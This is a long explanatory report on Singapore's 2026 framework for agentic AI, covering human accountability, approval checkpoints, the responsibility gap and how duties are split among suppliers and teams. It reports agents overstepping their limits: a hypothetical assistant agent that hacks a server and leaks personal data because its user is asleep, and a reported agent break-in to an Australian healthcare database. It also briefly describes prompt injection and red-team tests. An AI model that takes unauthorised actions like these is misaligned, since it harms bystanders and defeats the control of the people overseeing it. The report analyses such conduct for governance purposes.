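# Human accountability and approval checkpoints for AI agents in Singapore's guidance

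## The framework and the ideas it starts from

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is Singapore's guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents. It comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency. An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal a user has set. Given a complaint about a late parcel, for instance, an agent might look up the order, write to the courier and send the customer a replacement. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the humans who oversee them, remain accountable for such actions. This is harder to put into practice because agents work fast and in volume, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything they do "becomes impractical at scale".

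Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced the framework on 22 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Her ministry (MDDI) described it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as the first in the world to give enterprises a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. It is intended for deployers, meaning organisations that use agents, whether they built or bought them.

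The framework is voluntary. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, describes it as an addition to Singapore's "non-binding, best-practice" guidance on AI. It contains no penalties and usually says that organisations "should consider" a measure. Ordinary law still applies to whatever an agent does. IMDA, in its role as the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), stated that adopting the older *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), on which the new one builds, would not absolve an organisation from complying with existing laws, and that sectors such as finance and healthcare may have rules of their own.

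IMDA divides its advice into four dimensions. "Assess and bound the risks upfront" means choosing tasks that suit an agent and limiting, before launch, the tools and data it can reach. "Make humans meaningfully accountable" means dividing duties among teams and suppliers, and setting checkpoints where an agent must wait for human approval before continuing. "Implement technical controls and processes" covers limits in the software, testing before launch and monitoring afterwards. "Enable end-user responsibility" means telling the people who deal with an agent what it can do, and training the staff who work with one to oversee it without losing their own skills. The four dimensions form a cycle, so a deployer that finds an anomaly during monitoring should return to its risk assessment.

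### What changed between January and June

IMDA published Version 1.0 of the framework on 22 January 2026 and asked companies for comments and case studies. More than 60 companies responded, and IMDA published Version 1.5 on 20 May. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, in *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), says the feedback covered multi-agent systems, third-party agents, and automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has been reliable so far. IMDA updated Version 1.5 on 5 June, and the only new entry in the summary of changes was a case study from the pharmaceutical company MSD.

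On accountability, automation bias and users, the two versions compare as follows.

| | Version 1.0 (22 January) | Version 1.5 (20 May, updated 5 June) |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | One role covers every company that supplies an agent platform or a finished agent | Platform providers and system providers (or app developers) have separate roles; new advice deals with outside agents that a deployer cannot easily observe or control |
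| Automation bias | Deployers should audit human oversight regularly; no method given | Deployers can track how often reviewers reject or modify agent actions and how long they take, and look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm |
| Users | Deployers should declare upfront that the user is dealing with an agent, and help staff keep basic skills | The declaration belongs in the interface, at the point of interaction; staff should have a way to report an agent's wrong actions; lost skills also count as a risk to business continuity |

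The revised framework keeps two parts of the January version almost word for word: the sentence that makes deployers and human overseers accountable, and the list of four kinds of action that should trigger approval. In response to four months of comments from industry, it adds more advice on checking whether approval works.

### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA says there is no agreed definition of an agent, so it describes one by its parts. A simple chatbot has a language model, instructions and perhaps a memory. An agent also has planning, tools (the means to write to a file, change a database or make a payment) and protocols, the standard ways of communicating with tools and other agents. Tools make most of the practical difference. An agent that gets a date wrong can book a patient's appointment for the wrong day, whereas a chatbot only shows the wrong date to someone, who may notice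 the mistake. Version 1.5 adds controls, including human approvals, to the January text's list of an agent's core components.

Two measures describe how much an agent can do. The first is its *action-space*, the range of actions open to it, which depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. An agent with a narrow action-space works in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment from which it cannot affect any other system. A wider action-space includes the organisation's internal databases, and an even wider one includes outside services. The action-space also depends on whether the agent can only read from each system or can also write to it. Agents that operate a computer through its screen, by clicking and typing, have a very large action-space because they can do whatever a person could do at the same machine.

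*Autonomy* is the degree to which an agent can decide for itself how to reach its goal. According to IMDA, it depends mainly on the agent's instructions and the level of human involvement. An agent that must follow a detailed standard operating procedure makes few decisions at each stage, while one told to use its own judgement can define the whole workflow.

An agent's action-space and autonomy can vary independently, as IMDA illustrates with a software engineering agent. One version can search and read any file to diagnose a fault without approval, but it cannot change anything or access outside systems. It has a lot of autonomy in a small action-space. Another version can browse the web and modify files, but only if a human approves each step or it follows a fixed procedure. It has a larger action-space but less autonomy. A deployer worried about an agent can therefore take away some of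 its tools or some of its discretion. The choice matters because a human checkpoint mostly limits discretion, so the agent keeps the dangerous tool but a person must approve its use.

### Four levels of human involvement

IMDA sets out four levels, and refers readers to work on agent autonomy from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

- *Agent proposes, human operates.* The human reviews and approves every action. A coding agent that can list the files in a directory, but must ask before it reads any of them, comes close to this.
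- *Agent and human collaborate.* The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment. The human can also pause the agent or take over its work at any time.
- *Agent operates, human approves.* The agent needs approval only at critical steps or after failures. IMDA's examples are deleting a database and making a payment above a predefined amount.
- *Agent operates, human observes.* The agent completes its task without approval, though somebody may audit its actions later. At Dayos, a business automation company, an agent resets employees' passwords with no engineer involved, and a reviewer audits a sample of its work afterwards.

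Payments appear in both of the middle levels, and the only difference is the threshold above which the agent must ask a human. An agent that asks before every payment is collaborating with a human. If the company lets it make small payments without asking, the same agent, with the same tools, is operating while a human approves. The levels therefore suit kinds of action better than whole systems, and one agent can be at several levels. For example, the Dayos agent resets passwords on its own but needs an engineer's approval to correct a faulty connection between two business systems.

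IMDA also made a small revision to the strictest level. In January it described a human who "directs and approves" every step. Since May it has described one who "reviews and approves" every action. IMDA does not explain the change, but the newer wording seems more accurate, because even at this level the agent proposes an action first and the person then judges it.

### From one decision to a chain of actions

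The idea of matching human involvement to risk is older than AI agents. PDPC released its first framework in January 2019 and the second edition a year later. PDPC distinguished three models by the human's role in the AI's decision.

With a *human in the loop*, the AI only makes recommendations, and nothing happens until a person gives the command. For example, a doctor may use AI to identify possible diagnoses of an unfamiliar condition, but the doctor makes the final decision. With a *human out of the loop*, the system decides and nobody can override it, as when an online shop's software chooses which products to show a visitor. With a *human over the loop*, a person supervises the system and can take control when something unexpected happens. PDPC's example is a driver who lets a GPS navigation system plan the route but changes the settings when there is a traffic jam.

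An organisation chooses among the three by estimating how likely a decision is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, then placing the decision on a matrix with those two axes. PDPC gives the example of a shop that uses software to recommend food products. A bad recommendation does little damage because the customer still decides whether to buy, so the shop can leave humans out of the loop even if the software errs often. A wrong diagnosis in a hospital could do far more harm. PDPC adds that organisations may also consider the kind of harm, whether it is reversible, and whether a human could do the job at all.

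That last consideration can be enough to decide the question. Grab, the Singapore ride-hailing company, told PDPC that it makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. At ten seconds per review, Grab would need more than 800 people reviewing allocations at all times. It chose to leave humans out of the loop partly for that reason and partly because a poor allocation rarely endangers anyone.

PDPC's guidance assumes that there is one decision to review. The AI produces an output such as a prediction, a recommendation or a classification, and the organisation decides whether a person should check it before it takes effect. An agent instead produces a series of actions, each based on the ones before, so an early error can cause harm even if every later step is sensible given what came before it. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain management agent that hallucinates an inventory figure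 and then, in later steps, orders far too much or too little stock.

The more steps a task has, the more likely an agent is to make a mistake somewhere in it. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent and never corrected. A one-step task then goes wrong 1% of the time and a 20-step task about 18% of the time, since 0.99 to the power of 20 is about 0.82. The 18% figure is only a guide, because real agents sometimes catch their own mistakes and their errors cluster. But an organisation that judged its agent by the reliability of single steps would badly underestimate the risk of the whole task.

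The older models fit such a chain poorly, because "in the loop" could now mean approving the plan, every action, a few actions or only the last one. Approving every action brings back the problem of volume that Grab faced, and IMDA warns that requiring people to oversee agents continuously can wear down their attention. Supervising from over the loop is also difficult, because agents may act too quickly for a supervisor to detect and stop an unauthorised action before it does harm. The two middle levels of IMDA's scale address these problems by letting the agent run but making it stop at the actions that matter most.

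The new framework keeps probability and severity but calls them likelihood and impact, and it lists more factors that affect them. According to IMDA, autonomy, complicated tasks and systems of many interacting agents all raise the likelihood of error. The impact depends partly on the scope of an agent's actions and whether anyone can undo them. Access to external systems affects both likelihood and impact, since an agent that can reach the web can leak data and can also take in hostile instructions from a page it reads.

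A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to handle 1,000 refund requests a day. The agent reads each customer's message, looks up the order, checks the claim against the returns policy and pays the refund. A supervisor must approve every refund above S$200, which comes to 100 a day, and the agent settles the other 900 alone. The model, the agent software and the payment tool come from three outside companies. On IMDA's scale, this is "agent operates, human approves". The supervisor steps in only at the last step of a large refund, after the agent has checked the claim.

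## What it means to be accountable for an agent

IMDA's main principle is that deployers and human overseers "remain accountable" for what agents do, but the framework does not define "accountable". In everyday speech, the word can refer to a duty to explain, an assigned role or legal liability, and a deployer needs to know which of these it has taken on.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

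*Accountability* is the duty to answer for what an agent did, to explain it and to put it right. *Responsibility* is a task or duty that an organisation assigns to a person, a team or another company. *Liability* is the legal duty to pay for a harm or accept punishment for it.

Suppose the retailer's refund agent misreads a new returns policy and wrongly refuses 40 small claims. An engineer was responsible for testing the agent after each policy change. The retailer is accountable to the 40 customers, which means it must find out what happened, tell them and pay them. Whether a customer could win in court is a matter of liability, which depends on the terms of sale and consumer law.

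The three do not always occur together. If the retailer spots the error that evening and pays everyone, it has answered for its agent, and probably nobody has a loss to sue over. If a supplier has agreed by contract to cover such losses, the supplier bears the cost, but the customers still look to the retailer for an explanation. The engineer's company may owe people an answer even if the engineer ran every required test.

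IMDA's principle is about accountability in this sense. The framework advises deployers to give users enough information "to hold the organisation accountable", which fits a duty to answer better than a court's power to award damages. It mostly reserves the plural "responsibilities" for tasks it suggests dividing among teams. It treats liability as arising outside the framework, for example when it lists actions that "may trigger liability" among those needing human approval. Because the framework is voluntary, a deployer does not incur liability merely by ignoring it.

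The ministry has kept to the same idea when members of parliament have asked about liability. In August 2026, Cai Yinzhou asked what standard of care applies to deployers of agents that act without human review of individual decisions. A standard of care is the level of caution below which a court will find a defendant negligent. MDDI (2026) did not name a standard, but replied that human and organisational accountability is central to Singapore's approach, and that deployers should have designated oversight roles and controls suited to the risk.

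### The argument for holding the deployer accountable

IMDA asserts its principle more than it argues for it, but its documents and the ministers' speeches contain the parts of an argument:

1. An agent cannot answer for its own acts.
2. Someone must answer for them.
3. The deployer chose to use the agent and can limit what it does.
4. So the deployer must answer.

Under present law, AI agents are neither human nor legal persons and cannot meaningfully be held accountable for harm, as IMDA observes in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, a discussion paper of May 2026. An agent can help explain or correct its actions, for example by keeping a log of its steps or reversing a payment. But it has no money of its own, so penalising it would give a victim nothing.

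A Canadian case illustrates what would happen without this premise. Chang (2026), in *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a traveller, Jake Moffatt, that he could pay full fare and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and told a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for what it wrote. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay. The decision does not bind courts in Singapore. A legislature could make agents legal persons with assets, as legislatures have done for companies, but somebody would still have to provide them.

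The second premise is less obvious, because people accept that nobody answers for a lightning strike. But somebody runs an agent for their own benefit, and if nobody answers for its mistakes, the loss stays with customers or with bystanders who had no say in its use. The premise is more convincing for explanation and repair than for blame. Even when nobody is to blame for a harm, there can still be an organisation that ought to find out why it happened and stop it happening again.

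Part of the third premise is that the deployer *chose* to use the agent, which is sometimes only loosely true. Software vendors add agents to products that a company already uses. MSD, the pharmaceutical company, responds by confining such agents to the vendor's own product by default. Employees also adopt tools on their own initiative. AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026) reports that an employee of the food company Bee Cheng Hiang used an AI-generated script to send emails and exposed more than 95,000 customers' addresses. The tool was a script, not an agent, but an unapproved agent would raise the same problem. The company is then accountable for failing to notice or prevent the agent's use, which is a weaker ground for accountability than having chosen the agent.

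The claim that the deployer can *limit* the agent is harder to defend, because an agent may do something that nobody foresaw. Chang retells a hypothetical case from IMDA's discussion paper. A woman tells her personal assistant agent to sign her up at midnight for a class. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it without being told to, obtains the data and leaks other people's personal information. The agent notes in its reasoning log that hacking is a serious step and that it would normally consult her first, but that she is asleep and the class may fill up.

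Deployers can foresee that an agent may exceed its authority, even when nobody could have predicted the particular incident. IMDA lists unauthorised actions among its five types of agent risk, so deployers have had warning. That warning became much stronger in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian national healthcare database. The Business Times article *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) describes the break-in as the first known case of AI hacking a government network. A deployer that now gives an agent open internet access can hardly call such behaviour unimaginable.

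A deployer can also control an agent without predicting it. An agent in a sandbox with no network connection cannot break into anyone's server, whatever plan it forms, but it also cannot do useful online tasks such as booking a class. The more useful an agent is in the outside world, the more its deployer depends on its choices, so the premise about control is weakest for agents with the largest action-space.

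IMDA's remarks on *residual risk*, the risk that remains after every precaution, suggest a firmer basis for the argument. IMDA says that some risk will always remain and that each organisation should decide whether it can accept it. A deployer that considers this risk and launches the agent anyway has accepted that there may be surprises, and it keeps the profit if there are none. Its accountability then comes from the decision to run the agent, which was fully under its control even if the agent's later behaviour was not.

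By this argument, the deployer must answer for the agent, but others may share that responsibility. Chang lists the model's developer, the toolmakers, the platform, the cloud host and the user, each of which controls only "a slice". They divide the work and the cost largely by contract. Singapore's cyber and digital agencies warned in a 6 November advisory on personal agents that private users also remain responsible and may be liable, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026).

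### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the best-known objection in 2004. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could predict and control its behaviour. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Matthias concluded that neither of them is responsible, and since the machine cannot be responsible either, nobody is. He called this the *responsibility gap*. His argument implies that it would be unfair to blame the woman in the midnight booking example for a hack she neither ordered nor expected.

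*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) summarises several philosophers' replies. Peter Königs doubts that such gaps are a real problem, a position the paper associates with the view that existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap and proposes a forward-looking responsibility to correct what went wrong. Trystan Goetze argues that people can be vicariously responsible for a machine through their "moral entanglement" with it, roughly as a parent may feel bound to apologise for a child.

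Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci instead split the problem into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Matthias's argument works best against culpability, because if nobody was careless, perhaps nobody deserves blame. But IMDA's principle requires a company to investigate an accident, explain it and compensate the victims, which the company can do without having foreseen the accident. The argument does still limit what the principle can justify, since a deployer cannot infer from "you remain accountable" that the supervisor on duty deserves punishment.

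### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga try to turn the responsibility gap into a theorem. They cite Singapore's framework as one of several that assume human accountability is achievable without saying when. Their model consists of people and AI agents who influence one another, and the task is to divide responsibility for each type of outcome among them. They require any legitimate division to satisfy four axioms:

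- *Attributability.* Only participants whose actions affected the outcome bear a share.
- *Foreseeability bound.* Nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given to the outcome, knowing what they knew and doing what they did.
- *Non-vacuity.* At least one participant bears more than a trivial share.
- *Completeness.* The shares add up to 100%.

They also assume that each agent's behaviour combines what its human supervisor would want with what the agent chooses independently. They further assume that the pattern of influence among the participants stays fixed, that feedback among them settles into one stable result, and that anyone who affects an outcome can foresee it at least in part.

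On these assumptions, accountability fails when two conditions hold together. First, there is a feedback loop containing at least one human and one AI agent, in which each participant's output affects the next and eventually comes back to the first. Second, the agents in such loops are autonomous enough. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: *executive autonomy*, the share of its actions that fall outside what its supervisor would approve, and *epistemic autonomy*, the degree to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. The second condition holds when the product for the least autonomous agent, *L*, exceeds a threshold called the "accountability horizon", which is 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of participants in the smallest loop.

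The proof considers outcomes that depend only on the participants in the loop. By attributability, nobody else can bear a share of the responsibility for them. Each participant has to predict agents whose choices are partly hidden, and Tibebu and Shemtaga show that no participant can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *L*. By the foreseeability bound, no share can exceed that figure, so the *n* shares total at most *n*(1 − *L*). Completeness requires them to total 1. With three participants and *L* = 0.7, they total at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, which leaves at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned.

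Tibebu and Shemtaga work through three examples, then raise the autonomy of the second until it crosses the threshold.

| System | Lowest combined autonomy (*L*) | Threshold | Responsibility left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical support: 5 physicians, 3 AI agents | 0.175 | 0.667 | None |
| Financial trading: 10 staff, 8 AI agents | 0.621 | 0.667 | None |
| Policy advice: 20 officials and staff, 4 AI systems | Not relevant, as there is no loop | None | None |
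| The same trading system with more autonomy | 0.700 | 0.667 | 10% |

None of the three original examples meets the condition, and all the autonomy figures are illustrative inputs, not measurements of working systems. Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they say this only confirms the model's internal consistency.

Ordinary deployments are unlikely to meet the condition either. When the refund agent recommends a large refund, the supervisor decides and the case ends, so there is no loop. If the agent could revise and resubmit a rejected request, it and the supervisor would form a loop of two, and the threshold would be 0.5. Because neither factor can exceed 1, the agent's executive autonomy alone would have to be above 0.5. This means the agent would have to take more actions that the supervisor would not approve than ones the supervisor would, and few shops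 would keep such an agent. A trading firm might, since it may value an agent for making trades that no human would choose.

The foreseeability bound is also a questionable axiom. If a driver speeds through a town knowing there is a 1% chance of hitting someone, and does hit someone, the bound limits the driver's share of the responsibility to 1%, even though no AI is involved and few people would doubt that the driver must answer for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid such results below their threshold only by also requiring that the contributors' foresight total at least 100%. The law of negligence is more plausible here because liability depends on whether a reasonable person would have guarded against the risk, and the harm need not have been likely.

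In another respect, the theorem is too lenient for IMDA's purposes, because Tibebu and Shemtaga allow AI agents to bear shares of responsibility, which IMDA rules out. If only humans can be held responsible, one supervisor in a loop with one agent can never take more than 1 − *L* of the responsibility for an outcome that depends on both, so some responsibility is left unassigned whenever *L* is above zero. Under their axioms, the gap would therefore appear well before the horizon.

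The objection to both versions is that the model takes the agent, its permissions and the loop as given, so managers outside the loop have no effect on outcomes within it. In a real company, those managers decided that the loop should exist. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that adding audits or transparency cannot restore accountability while autonomy stays fixed, but they also say that transparency lowers epistemic autonomy, and a deployer can lower executive autonomy too. Their result is most useful as a warning about systems in which agents and people continually adjust to one another. There, a deployer should expect outcomes that no individual's foresight can explain, and should decide in advance who will be accountable for them.

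### What Singapore law adds

Singapore has no general statute on liability for AI agents, so any liability comes from existing law. In an October 2025 reply, MDDI (2025) named the Personal Data Protection Act among the laws that cover many AI risks. In July 2026, MDDI (2026) gave the example that employers must follow the fair-hiring rules of the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act even if they use AI tools. Such laws make deployers legally liable for part of what they are accountable for.

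IMDA's discussion paper considers whether private law can deal with the remaining cases. A working group of lawyers from government, universities, private practice and industry met between March and May 2026 to discuss who should bear the loss when an agent departs from its instructions despite safeguards. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* notes that the paper leaves out criminal law and data protection and makes no specific policy recommendations. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* compares the IMDA paper with a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology. Both the paper and the statement found that existing law, particularly contract and negligence, may cover many cases involving agents but needs adaptation.

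In the midnight booking example, the people whose data leaked had no contract with the woman or with the company that supplied her agent. To win in negligence, they would have to show that a defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable person would, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. A defendant would reply that nobody could have foreseen the hack. Matthias's objection is therefore stronger against a negligence claim than against IMDA's principle, and some victims may be owed an answer but unable to recover any money. A court might treat the framework as evidence of what a reasonable deployer does, which would give voluntary guidance some indirect legal weight.

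In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered the related question of whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's side cut its platform off from outside market prices. B2C2's program found too few orders to work out a price, so it used a preset price instead. It sold ether for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the going rate, to customers whose positions Quoine's software was closing. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

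Quoine argued that the sales were void for mistake. Under the doctrine it relied on, a contract fails if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. But no human on either side knew of the trades as they happened. Four of the five judges considered what the programmer of B2C2's software knew from the time of programming until the trades. They found that the programmer had not set the price believing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, so the contracts stood and Quoine was in breach. The fifth, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

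The majority in *Quoine* stressed that the programs were deterministic, meaning they did only what their programmers had written and always gave the same output for the same input. Nobody writes a rule for each decision made by an agent built on a language model, and the agent may respond differently to the same request on different days. A court could look to the developer who trained the model, the employee who wrote the agent's instructions or the user who set its goal, and these people may know quite different things. *Quoine* does not settle whose knowledge counts, but it suggests that a company whose purchasing agent agrees to a terrible price should not expect to escape the contract merely because no human saw the deal.

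### The ministers' statements, September to November 2026

The government's public position changed little in the autumn of 2026, although reports of rogue agents made it more urgent. On 17 September the minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI with civil aviation, which passengers trust because of hundreds or thousands of standards and regulations. She said that AI will need "similar set-ups" in time (*Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation*, AsiaOne, 2026). On 2 October she called for several layers of defence, including human oversight and clear limits on AI (Kenny Chee, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach*, Straits Times, 2026).

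The Australian breach prompted at least three members of parliament to ask about agents at the next sitting. Teo replied in writing on 6 October that no Singapore agency had received a report of a cyberattack on its systems by an unsupervised AI agent. Teo added that the government was continuing to study stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). Press reports of the reply do not specify the safeguards or give a date for them.

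The next day Tan Kiat How, the Senior Minister of State, told Parliament that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents, as does the principle of human accountability. He said the government was reviewing how to strengthen them. MDDI's written reply of October 2025 had used nearly identical words. Alex Yam asked whether AI developers must promptly notify the authorities of incidents, since OpenAI had discovered the Australian breach in August and told Australia only weeks later. Tan welcomed companies that take responsibility, but said the "onus" was on Singapore and its organisations to protect themselves. He also said the government would keep reviewing its rules on incident reporting.

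The ministry has not said what would make it replace guidance with binding rules. When Sylvia Lim asked in May what would trigger enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, MDDI (2026) answered that it would keep monitoring how sectors deploy agents and adjust the framework as necessary. In its July reply, the ministry gave general criteria: how people use a technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. It also said that sector guidelines that are not initially binding can give regulators useful feedback for later policy.

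On 4 November Tin Pei Ling proposed a national registry through which anyone could verify an agent's identity and mandate. According to CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026), Tin said that agents act on humans' behalf and need to be identifiable and accountable. Senior Minister of State Jasmin Lau supported the proposal's aims but placed accountability for agents with the people behind them. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) quotes Lau as saying, "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," and reports that Lau said there must always be someone behind every agent who does.

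Lau said people need to know three things before they can have confidence in an agent: which agent it is, how far its authority extends and who is accountable for it. Work on the first two is under way. IMDA and four companies, including Google and Cloudflare, are exploring whether the internet's Domain Name System, which matches website names to addresses, could also identify agents. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank, is working with financial institutions and AI firms on a system that checks an agent's identity and authority before a transaction and keeps a record that auditors can examine.

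GovTech, the government's technology agency, is building an internal registry of the agents that public bodies deploy and the officers responsible for them. IMDA similarly advises companies to link each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. If the link is to a supervising agent, the company has to follow the chain until it reaches a person. Lau said only that the government would assess whether a national registry might eventually be needed.

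## Dividing responsibility among companies and teams

Deployers seldom build the whole agent they are accountable for. The hypothetical retailer's refund agent combines one company's model, another's software and a third's payment tool. Several of the retailer's own teams chose the agent, set it up and now monitor it. IMDA warns that accountability can become diffuse when many parties are involved, so it advises deployers to decide in advance who is responsible for what.

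### The supply chain

IMDA's diagram of the "value chain" for agents has six roles:

- *Model developers* train the language models that agents run on.
- *Platform providers* offer the software and hosting that other companies use to build and run agents.
- *System providers or app developers* turn a model into a working agent with its own instructions and tools.
- *Tooling providers* connect agents to other systems, for instance to make payments.
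- The *deployer* puts the agent to use.
- *End users* deal with the agent or work with it.

The January version, IMDA's *MGF for Agentic AI*, combined platform providers and system providers in one role. IMDA separated them in May without giving a reason. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) says the change differentiates their roles and responsibilities, but does not list the responsibilities that differ.

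A likely reason is that no single party can guarantee the security of an agent whose parts come from different companies. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), a discussion paper by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and the research organisation FAR.AI, which IMDA cites for its value chain, makes this point and sets out what each company must do. The model's maker must keep it free of flaws such as poisoned training data, and the company that provides the tools for building and running agents must secure the infrastructure. The company that uses the agent must control what data it takes in and what it may do.

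By the same reasoning, platform providers and sellers of finished agents have different responsibilities. A platform provider does not know whether its customers will build refund agents or meeting schedulers, so it can hardly test whether refunds reach the right people. A company that sells a refund agent knows its purpose, wrote its instructions and chose its default settings, so a buyer can reasonably expect the company to have tested refunds.

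One company may hold several roles. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, develops language models, built the coding agent CodeBuddy and has its own engineers use it. Tencent is therefore a model developer, a system provider and a deployer. At the payments company Ant International, employees describe the workflow they want in plain language, and an agent builder turns it into code once they confirm it. These employees are end users who also do part of an app developer's job.

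Because these roles overlap, the retailer becomes partly an app developer if it rewrites the instructions that came with its refund agent. It will then find it harder to blame the vendor when something goes wrong. With open-source software, there may be no vendor to blame. IMDA's case study concerns OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal assistant agents that launched with limited security controls. A company that downloads and adapts such software takes on most of a system provider's work, usually without any commitments from a supplier.

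### What deployers can ask of suppliers

IMDA's framework is written for deployers, so it contains almost no direct guidance for model developers. It affects developers through deployers, which can negotiate a contract, demand information or choose another product.

IMDA advises deployers to clearly specify each party's obligations in contracts, particularly for security, performance guarantees and data protection. If the contract leaves gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether the risk is acceptable. A deployer may be unable to see what information an outside agent relies on, what it infers from conversations, or how its supplier stores and uses data. IMDA therefore says deployers should require suppliers to disclose what their agents can do and how they handle data.

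Deployers should also ask for technical features that give them some control. IMDA's examples include access keys that work only for certain functions, tokens that identify each agent, and logs of the tools an agent has used. If a product lacks these features, the deployer can buy another, build its own, or narrow the agent's job, for example by keeping sensitive data away from it. The retailer might ask for a log of every payment request and a key that permits refunds but no other transfers. If the vendor refuses, the retailer can let the agent recommend refunds and have staff pay them.

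*Securing Agentic AI* addresses suppliers more directly. It lists tasks for model developers, such as documenting the limits of a model's autonomy, and says vendors should tell buyers about the risks in an agent's workflow. It also gives more specific advice on contracts, recommending that buyers insist on audit trails, human oversight and "clear liability structures". But it is a discussion paper, no more binding on suppliers than the framework, and it acknowledges that the division of responsibility for failures among developers, deployers and vendors is "still unclear".

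### Sharing responsibility by control

Singapore's guidance on generative AI, published two years earlier, says more about how companies should share responsibility. AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) notes that generative AI has several layers of technology, so "the allocation of responsibility may not be immediately clear", and compares this with cloud computing. Cloud companies publish shared responsibility models that set out which protections the company provides and which customers must provide themselves. Typically the company secures its data centres and the customer decides who may log in.

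Morgan Lewis' *Singapore expands its AI governance approach to include generative AI* (2024) explains how this would carry over to AI. Each party's responsibility would depend on its level of control in the development chain, so that whoever can protect end users has to do so. The parties would agree on these responsibilities upfront, and the guidance also covers how people can obtain redress for problems that emerge later. For agents, the industry coalition CoSAI similarly wants accountability clearly divided among model producers, agent developers, service implementers and the humans on whose behalf agents act.

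Control is a sensible basis for deciding who should prevent a failure, since only the model's developer can retrain it and only the retailer can decide that the agent needs no access to staff records. This basis is less useful to a customer who wants an explanation, because a harmful action may depend on the model's reading of a message, the vendor's instructions and the retailer's permissions together. *Securing Agentic AI* adds that buyers of online software cannot inspect the underlying models, and that control can shift over time if a system learns from data. Customers would find it even harder than those buyers to work out who controlled each part of the system.

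Under the 2026 framework, the deployer answers to the customer and then works out with its suppliers who had control, so the customer does not have to. This is compatible with a framework that divides responsibility by control if the deployer drafts its contracts on that basis. For example, a contract could require whoever can replace the model to give notice before doing so.

### Four groups inside the deployer

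IMDA also suggests how to divide duties within the organisation. Its groups, listed below, are illustrative because companies are organised differently. The last column applies them to the retailer.

| Group | Main duties | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision makers, such as board members and department heads | Set goals, permitted uses and limits on data; decide how the company manages risk and escalates problems | Allow the agent to pay refunds of up to S$200 alone |
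| Product teams, such as product managers and engineers | Design, test, roll out and monitor the agent; teach users to use it responsibly | Rerun old refund cases after each change to the agent |
| Cybersecurity teams | Set baseline safeguards; study likely attacks and stage them as tests | Hide instructions in a customer's message and see whether the agent obeys |
| Users | Use the agent responsibly, attend training, follow policies and report faults promptly | Review large refunds and report strange recommendations |

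IMDA counts people who oversee agents as users, so the supervisor who approves large refunds belongs to that group. So do employees who only rely on an agent's output, although a supervisor's approval can release a company's money. A deployer would do well to describe the supervisor's job separately. It should also add the staff who buy software and negotiate contracts, whom the illustration omits even though IMDA relies on contracts to assign responsibilities to suppliers.

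Gaps in responsibility can also arise between teams that have each done their work properly. IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. If a different product team owns each agent, both agents can pass their tests and the company can still block refunds that customers were promised. IMDA recommends testing agents together as well as individually, and somebody has to be responsible for the joint test.

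### PwC Singapore's division of duties

PwC Singapore, part of the professional services network, organises responsibility around a single system. Its in-house AI team, the AI Factory, built an application that drafts research and analysis sections for internal reports. A user chooses the sections, and three agents working mostly in sequence retrieve source material and write a draft based on PwC's templates. In its case study for the framework, PwC divides the duties as follows:

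- The *use case owner* confirms that the application meets a legitimate business need and suits its purpose. The owner remains accountable for its responsible use and for making sure there is appropriate human oversight.
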